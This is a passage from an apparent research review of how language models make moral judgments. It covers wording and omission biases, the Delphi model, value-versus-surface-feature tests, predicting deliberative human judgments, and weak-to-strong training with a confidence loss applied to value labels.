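Reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's overall bias 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, the most extensive reasoning nearly removed the effect of position, but the effect of the word remained.

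These results confirm that wording can strongly change a model's moral answers, including in newer models. But they revise the idea of a general bias towards "no", because the cause and even the direction of the bias differ between models. Huang did not compare the models with people or with their own pretrained versions, so the study doesn't test whether chatbot training causes the bias.

Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral answers. They concluded that they could not uphold earlier findings about how well models' moral judgments match people's.

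The models' judgments do seem steadier than the apparent bias suggests. When Huang let models state a decision in their own words and had other models classify it, 97.5% of the responses chose one option. These decisions largely agreed with the models' ratings of the same options on numerical scales (a median correlation of 0.87). A developer could therefore remove part of the apparent bias by changing the answer format, without knowing what people would endorse on reflection, but a bias that also appears in free text would need a different remedy.

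### Omission bias where moral theories disagree

Lee and colleagues' test of omission bias, which includes the injured deer, uses dilemmas on which moral theories conflict. They started with 657 pairs of questions and had a language model answer each pair in five roles: a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. They kept a pair only if at least one role consistently favored one outcome and another consistently favored the other, which left 218 pairs. The test counts only answers that favor inaction in both questions in a pair.

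| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% |

A model that picked each answer at random would choose inaction in both versions 25% of the time and action in both 25% of the time. Most of these models choose inaction in both far more often than action in both, so random answers can't explain the pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash chooses action in both more often, so its low rate of omission bias doesn't mean that it is consistent.

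On average, the models showed omission bias in about 30% of the selected pairs and 12% of a sample from the rest. They were most inclined to do nothing where the theories disagreed most. Within each family, the larger model showed less omission bias, much as the larger students in the OpenAI experiments copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. But larger and smaller models can also differ in training data and fine-tuning, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that the pattern holds generally.

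The study extends Cheung and colleagues' finding to more situations and more models, but it leaves the cause less certain. In both versions of every question, "no" means not acting, so a model with no preference for inaction but a strong tendency to answer "no" would get the same score as one that dislikes acting. The word effects Huang measured are large enough that this tendency could explain a good part of the result. Questions such as "do you stay on the call?", where "yes" means carrying on as before, avoid the problem. Lee and colleagues also had no human participants, so they can't say whether these models exaggerate a human bias.

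Lee and colleagues tried four ways of making the models think before answering. Reasoning step by step, or stating a general moral principle first, lowered the average rate of omission bias. Giving a tentative answer and then arguing against it, or imagining the same situation with the default reversed, raised the rate. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model which has already answered "no" may use the extra reasoning to justify that answer. The two successful methods also made some models choose action in both versions more often, so part of the improvement came from replacing one inconsistency with another.

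### Delphi

Delphi is the closest existing model to a value predictor trained on ordinary judgments. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built it to predict what Americans would say about everyday situations, such as ignoring a phone call or mowing the lawn late at night, and describe it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They started with an 11-billion-parameter language model that already had extra training on common-sense questions, and fine-tuned it on 1.7 million moral judgments. Most of these came from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

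On new examples from the same collection, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time, while GPT-4, given no examples, matched them 79.5% of the time. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that general alignment training doesn't enable a model to fully predict people's moral judgments. But the score measures agreement with the crowdworkers' original judgments, so GPT-4 would also be marked wrong in any case where the crowdworkers would change their minds and agree with it.

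Delphi scored 86.9% when trained on 0.1% of the examples, at most 1,700 judgments, and 93.2% on a larger test when trained on the full set. This supports the idea that a small number of labels can bring out what a model learned earlier. The gain of about 6 points from the remaining labels could reflect finer moral distinctions, the crowdworkers' particular habits, or both.

The researchers looked for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups and asking Delphi about statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that every group should have every right and counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, but with 6.07% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor or homeless people. It never disagreed when the group was defined by gender or sexual orientation.

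When the researchers changed the wording to say that poor people *should* have the right to own property, the overall rate fell to 0.2%. They suggest that Delphi had also learned people's aspirations against prejudice. If so, it had learned something closer to a reflective answer, which the right question could bring out. But the original statements can also be read as descriptions of the world, where many poor people are denied their rights. Some of the 1.3% may therefore reflect a pessimistic view of the facts rather than a moral bias.

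The source of Delphi's bias is also unclear. Jiang and colleagues did not give the same test to the crowdworkers, so nobody knows whether Delphi was more or less prejudiced than the crowdworkers were. Its training data included about 28,000 judgments from a dataset on social bias, which the researchers added to counter prejudice. The remaining bias could come from the other judgments or from pretraining.

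Delphi's cultural mistakes are easier to trace to the people whose judgments it learned from. It called eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there consider it unclean. More labels from the same crowdworkers would probably not correct this.

Critics of this approach question whether ordinary people are competent judges for this purpose, and some doubt that anyone should teach morality to machines. Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes people's judgments and does not prescribe moral truth. The philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal for finding patterns in many people's judgments inspired the project, but the researchers note that Rawls later accepted that such judgments can share a prejudice. His solution was both to revise principles to fit judgments and to reject judgments that conflict with principles of justice.

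Saying that Delphi describes people's moral judgments answers its critics only as long as people use it for description. The researchers also used it to steer a story generator towards more moral sentences, which made its predictions a standard for what the generator wrote.

The researchers tried two ways of adding principles to the labels. For Delphi+, they collected questions that the public demo had answered badly, many of them about social justice, and had crowdworkers judge them. Training on these judgments reduced the model's disagreement with the human rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%, or from 0.2% to 0.1% with the "should" wording. Labels from the same kind of people therefore removed about half of the measured bias, but the researchers could choose the right questions only because they already recognized the demo's answers as mistakes.

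The other version handles odd requests such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs". It breaks the description into parts, collects Delphi's judgment of each, and applies ten general moral rules, such as a rule against killing. It then looks for conflicts among the results and chooses the most consistent overall answer. Such a system can overrule a biased prediction only where someone has written a rule that contradicts it.

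### The ETHICS tasks

Delphi also gives some evidence about ETHICS, the collection of moral judgments used for four of the language tasks in the OpenAI experiments. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Delphi on just 100 examples from each part of ETHICS, and its accuracy was 2.5% to 100.9% higher, in relative terms, than that of comparison models without Delphi's moral training. Learning everyday judgments thus helped it learn judgments based on particular moral theories.

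Burns and colleagues don't identify the ETHICS tasks in their charts. Results on those tasks would be the most direct weak-to-strong evidence about moral labels, but they would show only how a student handles a small model's mistakes about moral questions, not how it handles a bias in the human labels.

### Values and surface features that fit the same choices

Even labels without any bias can leave it open which concept a model should learn. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested what models do when a moral value and a superficial preference explain someone's choices equally well. The values included justice, avoiding harm and respect for tradition. The superficial preferences included formal or informal forms of address, and crowdworkers had confirmed that they were shallow. A typical test works like this:

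1. The model gets a list of one user's choices between AI assistants. The user always prefers an assistant that avoids harm and is formal to one that promotes justice and is informal.
2. A new choice swaps the styles, so the assistant that avoids harm is now informal and the one that promotes justice is formal.
3. The model predicts which assistant the user would choose.

The score is the share of predictions that follow the value. A model that always followed it would score 1, one that always followed the style would score 0, and one that guessed would score 0.5. Nine models averaged 0.30, and all of them scored below 0.5:

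| Family | Scores, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.34, 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.35, 0.23, 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27, 0.25 |
| Llama 3 | 0.37, 0.24 |

Larger models did slightly worse overall, but the larger Gemini model did better than the smaller one. Results also varied by value, with models following tradition in 51% of cases and universalism, which concerns the welfare of all people and nature, in 42%.

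A low score is not exactly a mistake, because the user in the example might really care more about formality. In Bayesian terms, the odds between the two explanations after seeing the choices are

P(value | choices) / P(style | choices) = [P(value) / P(style)] × [P(choices | value) / P(choices | style)]

Both explanations predict every choice in the list, so the last ratio is 1 and the examples don't change the odds. The score then measures the model's starting odds, here about 7 to 3 in favor of the style. This fits the finding that scores hardly changed when the list grew from a few choices to 40.

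When Ashkinaze and colleagues explicitly told the models to follow the deeper value, the average rose only to 0.33. The models did well when the researchers told them which values the options represented, so they apparently had trouble working out the value from the choices. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average to 0.25, partly because the reasoning often focused on the surface features.

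We don't know whether people would score above 0.5, because the researchers did not give them the same task. The human participants who checked that the options expressed the intended values knew the user's values in advance. The perfect match between value and style is also a worst case that real data rarely contains. The models saw examples only in a prompt, whereas a value predictor would learn from many thousands of labels during fine-tuning.

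Still, a starting preference for surface features would be a problem for a value predictor. In the earlier example, where the stories give the worst lies to foreign characters, the rules "judge worse lies more harshly" and "judge foreigners more harshly" fit fair labels almost equally well. The optimist's case requires models to favor the first rule from the start, but in these tests they mostly favored the more superficial explanation.

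### Human biases that models leave out

Models don't reproduce every human bias. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on questions where the correct answer is known. Some questions were about ambiguous stories involving people from different social groups, in which a stereotype suggests an answer that the story doesn't support. The models correctly said that the answer could not be determined 83% to 91% of the time, though they often refused to answer such questions. On opinion questions, the same models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, about twice as often as expected by chance. Developers have worked hard to remove stereotypes and probably paid much less attention to the order of options.

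Other human patterns carry over. *A moral Turing test* reports that two older GPT-3.5 models reproduced a well-known difference in people's answers to trolley problems. People are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they can do it from a distance than when they have to push someone onto the tracks. Whether this is a bias depends on whether people would stand by the difference after reflection, and some people would.

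The most direct evidence against copying comes from Liu and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that language models predict people will act more rationally than they do. The models' predictions of people's choices between gambles were closer to expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability, than the actual choices were. If this also holds for moral judgments, a model asked what raters would say might leave out some of their biases. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, caution against treating less bias as proof of better decisions. They stress that models tend to repeat the most common patterns in their training text.

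Fine-tuning on biased labels would probably wear this advantage down, like any other initial preference for fair answers.

Assuming that people are rational could even make a bias harder to correct, because a model that makes this assumption has to explain raters' answers by what they value. A parent who always gives a low limit for acceptable vaccine risk may really hold that limit, or bias may lead them to give a lower limit than the one they hold. The model would consider only the first possibility, so it would treat any bias as part of the parent's values.

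## Predicting considered judgments from quick ones

Collecting more quick answers can't separate a parent's bias from a settled view, but collecting a few slow ones might. A developer could therefore train a model on many quick answers and a few of the more expensive slow ones, with the aim of predicting the slow ones. Researchers at the University of Oxford and Ought, a research organization, tried this five years before the weak-to-strong experiments.

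### An early attempt with factual questions

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) wanted to predict judgments that take people a long time, such as a jury's verdict or a researcher's opinion of a new paper. A single such label could take five hours of work (Ought, *Predicting Slow Judgments*), so the researchers hoped to use quick answers as noisy labels for slow ones.

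The researchers designed two tasks with factual answers. In one, people estimated whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. In the other, people judged whether a claim by an American politician or journalist was true, and could search the web. In both tasks, people gave each answer as a probability.

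People had 15 seconds to give a quick answer to an estimation question, 60 more seconds to revise it, and another 180 seconds to give their slow answer. For political claims, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. 619 people gave 18,577 answers to 2,379 estimation questions, and 594 people gave 7,974 answers about 1,769 political claims. Most were volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities, and the typical participant answered only five questions per task.

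Write h(q, u, t) for the probability that person u gives for question q at time t, where t is 0 for the quick answer, 1 for the middle one and 2 for the slow one. An algorithm had to make a prediction ĥ(q, u, 2) for slow answers it had not seen, and its error was

average of [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]²

The algorithm therefore had to predict the person's own slow answer, whether or not it was true. If someone still believed a false claim after eight minutes of research, the algorithm had to predict that belief.

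Evans and colleagues hid many of the slow answers from the training data to imitate a developer who can collect only a few. Slow answers remained for 10% of the question-person pairs under light masking and 3% under heavy masking. For each slow answer in the test, they also hid the same person's middle answer to that question and, 80% of the time, the quick one, so the algorithms had to rely mostly on other people's answers.

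| Method | Political claims, all slow labels | Political claims, 3% of slow labels | Estimation, all slow labels | Estimation, 3% of slow labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Collaborative filtering (matrix factorization) | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Collaborative filtering (nearest neighbors) | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
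| Collaborative filtering (neural network) | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Average answer, given whether the statement is true | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

Collaborative filtering, the technique behind film recommendations, predicts one person's rating from the ratings of similar people. The regression did not use information about who had answered or what the question was about, but it did about as well as any other method without the answer key. With all the slow labels, the best methods had about 10% less error than always answering 50% on political claims, and 29% less on estimation questions. With 3% of the slow labels, they kept roughly two-thirds of that improvement.

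The predictor in the last row of the table did use the answer key. For each statement, it predicted the average answer that people gave to true statements or to false ones, depending on which the statement was. Predicting the truth with full confidence did far worse than always answering 50%, with errors of 0.242 and 0.216, because people were often unsure or wrong even after taking their time. Similarly, a model with excellent moral judgment could be poor at predicting what people would conclude after an hour of thought.

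### Problems with the data

Evans and colleagues said their dataset was probably not a good test of predicting slow judgments. The main problem was that quick and slow answers were too similar. Many people started at 50% and became more confident with time, but their slow answers were only somewhat more accurate than their quick ones. An algorithm can do well on such data without learning how deliberation changes people's answers. This probably explains why hiding 97% of the slow labels did so little harm.

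Differences between people were also hard to tell from noise. When the researchers ranked participants on half of their answers and checked the ranking against the other half, they could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally skilled. The algorithms therefore gained little from knowing who was answering.

With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms couldn't learn much from the questions either, and when the researchers tried language models, the models overfitted. This problem would probably be much smaller today, because current models have already learned a great deal about whales and American politics before they see any labels.

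Evans and colleagues recommended that future work use tasks that need more research, collect many more answers per person, and include questions without an objective answer. They had begun asking researchers to judge how useful various machine learning papers were for their own work, which is closer to a value judgment, but too few volunteers took part.

### Thinking time as an input

The design is more useful for value predictors than the results are. A model trained only on quick answers has to infer how people would revise them. If thinking time is one of its inputs, the model can learn from examples how answers change as people think longer.

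Suppose raters quickly score the seriousness of a lie in story x as f(x) + b(x), where f(x) is the score they would stand by and b(x) is a bias. After an hour of discussion, they subtract a correction c(x), so their score becomes f(x) + b(x) − c(x). A model trained only on quick scores learns f + b, and its data contain no information about c. If the model also gets some considered scores, each marked with the time spent, it can learn c and apply it to stories that have only quick scores.

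Suppose raters add 1 point to a story's score when the liar has a foreign name if they answer at once, but only 0.2 points after discussion. The correction is then 0.8 points. Each rater scores a story twice, once before discussion and once after, and the change between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1 point. With 400 pairs of scores, half of them for stories about liars with foreign names, the developer could estimate the correction with a standard error of 0.1 points. The developer could combine these pairs with 10,000 quick scores and would not need to know beforehand that names mattered. However, a model that has to find the relevant feature among many would need more pairs.

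This approach removes only the part of a bias that people correct during the recorded deliberation. The remaining 0.2 points would stay in the predictions. If a developer set the thinking time to a year but nobody in the training data thought for longer than an hour, the model's answer would be a guess.

Training on experimental data seems to help models predict how people respond under conditions the models have not seen. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments, and the models' predictions improved even for studies entirely absent from the training data. Thinking time could be one more condition in a dataset like this.

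### How well language models predict changes of opinion

A dataset for value predictors needs questions on which people change their answers, and many such questions exist. *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that average opinions often shift substantially in deliberative polls. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, 52.9% of moral judgments were utilitarian when people answered intuitively, 43.7% after they deliberated and 37.0% after a group discussion. Earlier research had suggested that deliberation makes people more utilitarian, so a developer who relied on it to correct these quick answers would have moved them in the wrong direction.

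Several studies from 2026 test whether language models can already predict such changes without special training. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters answered the same survey before and after reading balanced briefings and discussing them. Five models played these voters, based on 13 personal attributes such as party, age and income, and read the briefings. On questions about supporters of the other party, such as whether they think clearly, hostility changed as follows on a scale from 0 to 10:

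| | Average change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

Someone who simply predicted no change would have come closer to the real average than any of the five models.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the real participants also spent time in moderated groups and questioned experts, while the models only read. Adding other simulated voters' replies reduced the number of questions on which GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction from four of the five to one, but it increased Gemini's change from 6.5 times the human change to 18 times.

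Another experiment suggests that some of the simulated change had little to do with the arguments. Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess. The voters simulated by GPT-5.1 and Gemini both became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the change in the real voters.

The simulated South Korean panels had similar problems. Reading summaries of both sides lowered support for finishing the two nuclear reactors in five of six models, by up to 28 percentage points. The real panel's support rose slightly. Jang and colleagues also gave simulated citizens an argument against their current position and varied its supposed source. When the argument appeared to be the citizen's own previous statement, 81% to 93% switched sides, depending on the model. In every model, fewer switched when the argument was attributed to another participant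 than when it had no source.

Models predict people's later opinions better when given their first ones. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in the UK gave their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs before and after reading three Reddit comments on each topic. Given a person's real first answer, five of six models showed no systematic bias in predicting the second. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out, and the predictions were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The models changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and their ranking of how convincing the comments were was unrelated to people's.

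All six models failed to predict a person's second answer when they had to infer the first from demographics and personality. When the models had the real first answer, removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. This suggests giving a value predictor the person's quick answer as an input when it predicts the considered one. Evans and colleagues mostly hid the quick answer in their test.

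*Prediction of Social Science Experimental Results Using Large Language Models*, a much larger study, gives a more favorable picture of what models know about people. GPT-4's predictions of how treatments would affect Americans' responses had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual effects, even for unpublished experiments that could not have been in its training data. However, the predictions were systematically too large, which does not lower the correlation. A model that always predicted five times the true effect would still have a correlation of 1. If such a model corrected the raters' one-point penalty for foreign names, it would subtract 4 points instead of 0.8, and judge liars with foreign names 3 points more leniently than other liars.

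All of these studies of opinion change used prompted general-purpose models, so they don't show how well a model trained on many paired answers could predict such changes.

### Predicting future opinion

A developer could try to predict what society will think later instead of asking people to think for longer. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) proposes treating alignment partly as this kind of forecasting problem. Its test used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about subjects such as abortion, inequality and trust since 1972.

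A version of GPT-3.5 received survey results up to 2010 and predicted those for 2024 on 16 questions. Its average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for a forecast of no change. Opinion moved on 15 of the questions, and the model got the direction right on 14. But its training data ran until September 2021, so the data may already have included much of the change.

GPT-4o was a cleaner test because its training data ended before the 2024 survey began. The share of Americans who said that same-sex relations were not wrong at all had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% confidence interval from 66% to 72%. The share actually fell to about 55%, the first significant drop in decades.

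Ghenis argues that the long rise matters more than the recent fall for finding out what people would value with more security, better information and time to reflect. One piece of evidence is that 67% of the richest quarter of respondents accepted same-sex relations, compared with 43% of the poorest quarter. Ghenis acknowledges that income may not be the cause, since richer people also differ in education and where they live.

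Opinion can change for reasons other than reflection, so even a perfect forecast of later opinion would not be a forecast of reflective opinion. A society's average view can change because older people die and younger ones replace them, or because a political campaign makes an issue more divisive. The survey also changed from in-person interviews to mostly online questionnaires, which may have made people more candid. A perfect forecaster would have had to account for all this to predict 55%, and a correct prediction would not have shown whether people's views in 2021 or in 2024 were closer to what they would stand by on reflection. Dismissing the fall as temporary noise would require assuming that the earlier rise came from reflection.

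An individual's later answer isn't always the more thoughtful one either. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Some people considered fewer of the patients' characteristics over time. They may have found a principle they trusted or become bored. Keswani and colleagues conclude that whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither depends on why the preference changed.

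### A test with people as weak supervisors

A developer could combine the paired answers of the 2018 project with the weak-to-strong design to test directly whether a value predictor copies unreflective bias. Such an experiment could work like this:

1. A group of people answers a large set of yes-or-no moral questions, with a few seconds for each.
2. The same people answer the questions again after a fixed procedure. They might read arguments for both sides, see each question in several wordings and discuss it.
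3. For each question, the researchers record the majority's quick answer and its considered answer.
4. They fine-tune one copy of a language model on the quick answers. This is the strong student. Another copy, trained on the considered answers, provides the strong ceiling.
5. They train a third copy on all the quick answers and a small share of the considered ones, with thinking time as an input.
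6. They compare each copy's answers to new questions with the considered answers, and report separate scores for questions on which the majority changed its mind.

The experiment needs new questions because a model could otherwise memorize people's answers. In the 2018 project, the same question could appear in both the training and test data, answered by different people. New questions also matter because a value predictor is useful mainly for questions that nobody has deliberated about yet.

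Using majorities avoids a problem with individual answers. If people keep 90% of their quick answers, a person's quick answer predicts their considered one with 90% accuracy, and even a model trained on considered answers might not match that. The supervisor would then be more accurate than the ceiling, and PGR would make no sense. Majorities are easier to predict, but they hide some of the effects of deliberation. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyzes three large deliberative polls and finds that participants changed places relative to one another instead of all moving in the same direction. A model for predicting individuals would need a separate test, with each person's quick answer as an input.

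The questions on which the majority changed its mind are the most informative, because the student can't get them right by copying the quick answers. If they are yes-or-no questions, a perfect copy of the quick answers scores 0% on them. But guessing scores 50%, and always contradicting the quick answers scores 100%, so the student's results on the other questions matter too. Suppose the majority changed its mind on 100 of 1,000 questions. A student that gets 40 of these right but 60 of the other 900 wrong is right on 880 overall, fewer than the 900 that the quick answers get right.

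Some answers would change even without deliberation. Keswani and colleagues repeated six kidney decisions in every session, and people's answers to the same decision varied 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was difficult. If 10% of individual answers changed in the proposed experiment, all of those changes could be noise. The experiment would therefore need a second group that answers twice without deliberating in between. Only changes beyond those in this group would be evidence that deliberation had an effect. Taking the majority of many people's answers would also remove much of the noise, except on questions where opinion is nearly evenly split.

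Even with reliable majorities, the test would need many questions. If the considered answer differs on 10% of them, 1,000 questions yield 100 informative ones. For a student that gets about half of these right, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points, so a score of 50% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Halving the error would take 4,000 questions. If 20 people spent ten minutes on each of the first 1,000, the considered answers would take about 3,300 hours. At the $12 an hour that Keswani and colleagues paid, this would cost about $40,000 for the test questions alone, and 20 people are too few to settle close questions.

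Starting with existing deliberative polls would be cheaper. America in One Room has public data on the same people's answers before and after deliberation, but only for the 72 questions that Wali and Tayyab used. Even if opinion had changed on all of them, the standard error for a model's score on new questions would be about 6 points, no matter how many people had answered each one.

Researchers could save money by choosing questions on which they expect people to change their minds, such as stories that differ only in the liar's name. If 40% of the answers changed, 1,000 questions would give 400 informative ones and a standard error of 2.5 points. But the questions would mostly cover biases psychologists already know about, so a student's success on them would be weak evidence of how it handles biases nobody has noticed.

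## The confidence loss applied to value labels

Considered answers are hard to collect, so a developer might prefer a correction that needs only quick answers. The best-known candidate is the confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues added to ordinary fine-tuning so that a student could keep its own answer when the supervisor's label contradicted it.

### How the loss works

For a yes-or-no question, let w be the probability of "yes" in the weak label and p the probability the student currently gives. Let h be the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0: it is 1 if p is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. If CE(p, y) is the cross-entropy penalty for answering p when the target is y, the loss is

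(1 − α)·CE(p, w) + α·CE(p, h)

where α sets how much the student's own answer counts. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the two terms combine into one:

CE(p, (1 − α)·w + α·h)

The student therefore trains on a mixture of the supervisor's label and its own rounded answer. With α = 0.5, the target lies halfway between them.

The rounding is essential. If the target used p itself, the push on the student's log-odds would be proportional to (1 − α)(w − p), which is the push of plain fine-tuning scaled down by a factor of 1 − α. It would still reach zero only when p equals w, so the student would end up copying its supervisor just as completely, though more slowly.

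Burns and colleagues reset the threshold for every batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update, instead of fixing it at 0.5. They set it so that exactly half of the batch counted as "yes". With 32 examples in a batch, the 16 with the highest p got h = 1. This builds in the assumption that half of the correct answers are "yes", which was about right because the researchers had balanced their datasets. The adjustment made little difference for most models and datasets, but it helped significantly in a few cases.

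The weight α starts at 0 and rises steadily during the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. During this warm-up the student trains mostly on the weak labels, so the answer that the loss later reinforces reflects both pretraining and those labels.

### Two students and one biased label

Suppose the question is whether a lie was serious. The liar has a foreign name, and 80% of raters quickly answer "yes", though most of them would answer "no" on reflection. The weak label is then 0.8 for the biased answer. With α = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, two students who start with different answers get different targets:

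| | Student starting at 0.3 | Student starting at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer, rounded | 0 | 1 |
| Target | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Push towards "yes" with plain fine-tuning | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| Push towards "yes" with the confidence loss | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |

The confidence term pushes each student toward the answer it already favors. The student starting at 0.3 rises only to 0.4 and still disagrees with the raters. The student starting at 0.6 rises to 0.9 and becomes surer of the biased answer than the raters are.

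If the student's answers are 0.51 and 0.99, both round to 1 and get the same target, so the loss protects guesses as well as confident answers.

The target can also be written as w + α(h − w). Averaged over many questions, it is less biased than the labels only if the student leans toward the biased answer less often than the labels do. If the student leans that way on 30% of the stories about liars with foreign names, the average target is 0.55, compared with 0.8 for the labels. If it does so on 90%, the average rises to 0.85.

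The warm-up makes it harder for a student to keep an unpopular answer. Even for the student starting at 0.3, the target, (1 − α) × 0.8, stays above 0.5 until α passes 0.375. That happens 15% of the way through training if α rises to 0.5, or 10% if it rises to 0.75. If the labels have pushed the student's prediction over the threshold by then, the loss will keep it on the biased side. For a bias that 95% of raters share, α has to pass 0.474, so the labels have more time to push the prediction over.

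### Results on language tasks

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR across the 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student almost reached the strong ceiling. The student agreed with its supervisor less often, mainly because it repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, its answers matched the correct ones more often than they matched the supervisor's.

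The loss also reduced overfitting to the supervisor's errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training raised PGR by about 15 percentage points with plain fine-tuning, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it. When a student is barely more capable than its supervisor, there is little reason to expect its answer to be better when they disagree. The loss also did not help, or made results worse, on some datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels.

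The confidence loss hardly helped when the prompt included the weak label (average PGR 0.046 ± 0.108). The student probably learned to repeat the supervisor's label during the warm-up, while α was still small, so its "own" answers were then the supervisor's. A value predictor could likewise learn to repeat people's quick answers if pretraining has made them easy to predict.

*Explanation, Debate, Align* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2024) also reports lower agreement for its largest student than for its smallest. Agreement fell from 0.90 to 0.87 with plain fine-tuning and from 0.89 to 0.80 with the confidence loss. This fits the earlier result but adds little independent support, because the paper's main PGR figures, from about 25% to nearly 80%, repeat those of Burns and colleagues.

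Some theory links less agreement to larger gains. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* relates a student's gain over its supervisor to how much the two disagree. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, prove a version for classification with reverse KL, in which the student's error is at most

supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

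The proof assumes that only the student's last layer is trained and that this layer can express the correct answers exactly. Under those assumptions, the student disagrees with its supervisor because it can't fit some of the supervisor's errors. The confidence loss produces disagreement by changing the training target, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. A student that kept a prejudice its raters lacked would also disagree with them more.

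### Replications with other models

Later experiments with openly available models have found smaller and less consistent gains. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion on nearly the same language tasks. The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the advantage was small, and two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. EleutherAI notes that this doesn't clearly conflict with the original results, which also show little effect at roughly these model sizes.

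EleutherAI left out three of the four ETHICS datasets because the supervisor, the student and the strong ceiling all scored almost perfectly on them, leaving no gap to recover. The experiment therefore couldn't test, with these two models, whether the loss helps with most of the moral judgments in the original collection.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a student with 14 billion parameters on three of the tasks, which cover science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and everyday reasoning (CosmosQA). They used two supervisors, the old GPT-2 and a newer model with 1.8 billion parameters. PGR changed as follows:

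| Supervisor and task | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| 1.8 billion, SciQ | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| 1.8 billion, BoolQ | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| 1.8 billion, CosmosQA | 21% | 21% | 45% |

On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, the confidence loss made the student worse than its supervisor. With the better supervisor, it nearly doubled the student's PGR on the same task. A large capability gap between student and supervisor is therefore not enough to make the loss work.

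The selective method in the last column uses the student's own answer only where the student can probably judge the question correctly. Lang and colleagues trained the student to estimate this probability, using questions with known answers from another dataset. The student estimated a 99.6% chance that it could correctly judge whether cancer results when the cell cycle is no longer regulated, but only a 13.4% chance for the proposed answer "acid snow" to a question about acid rain. If the estimate was above 80%, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise it trained on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

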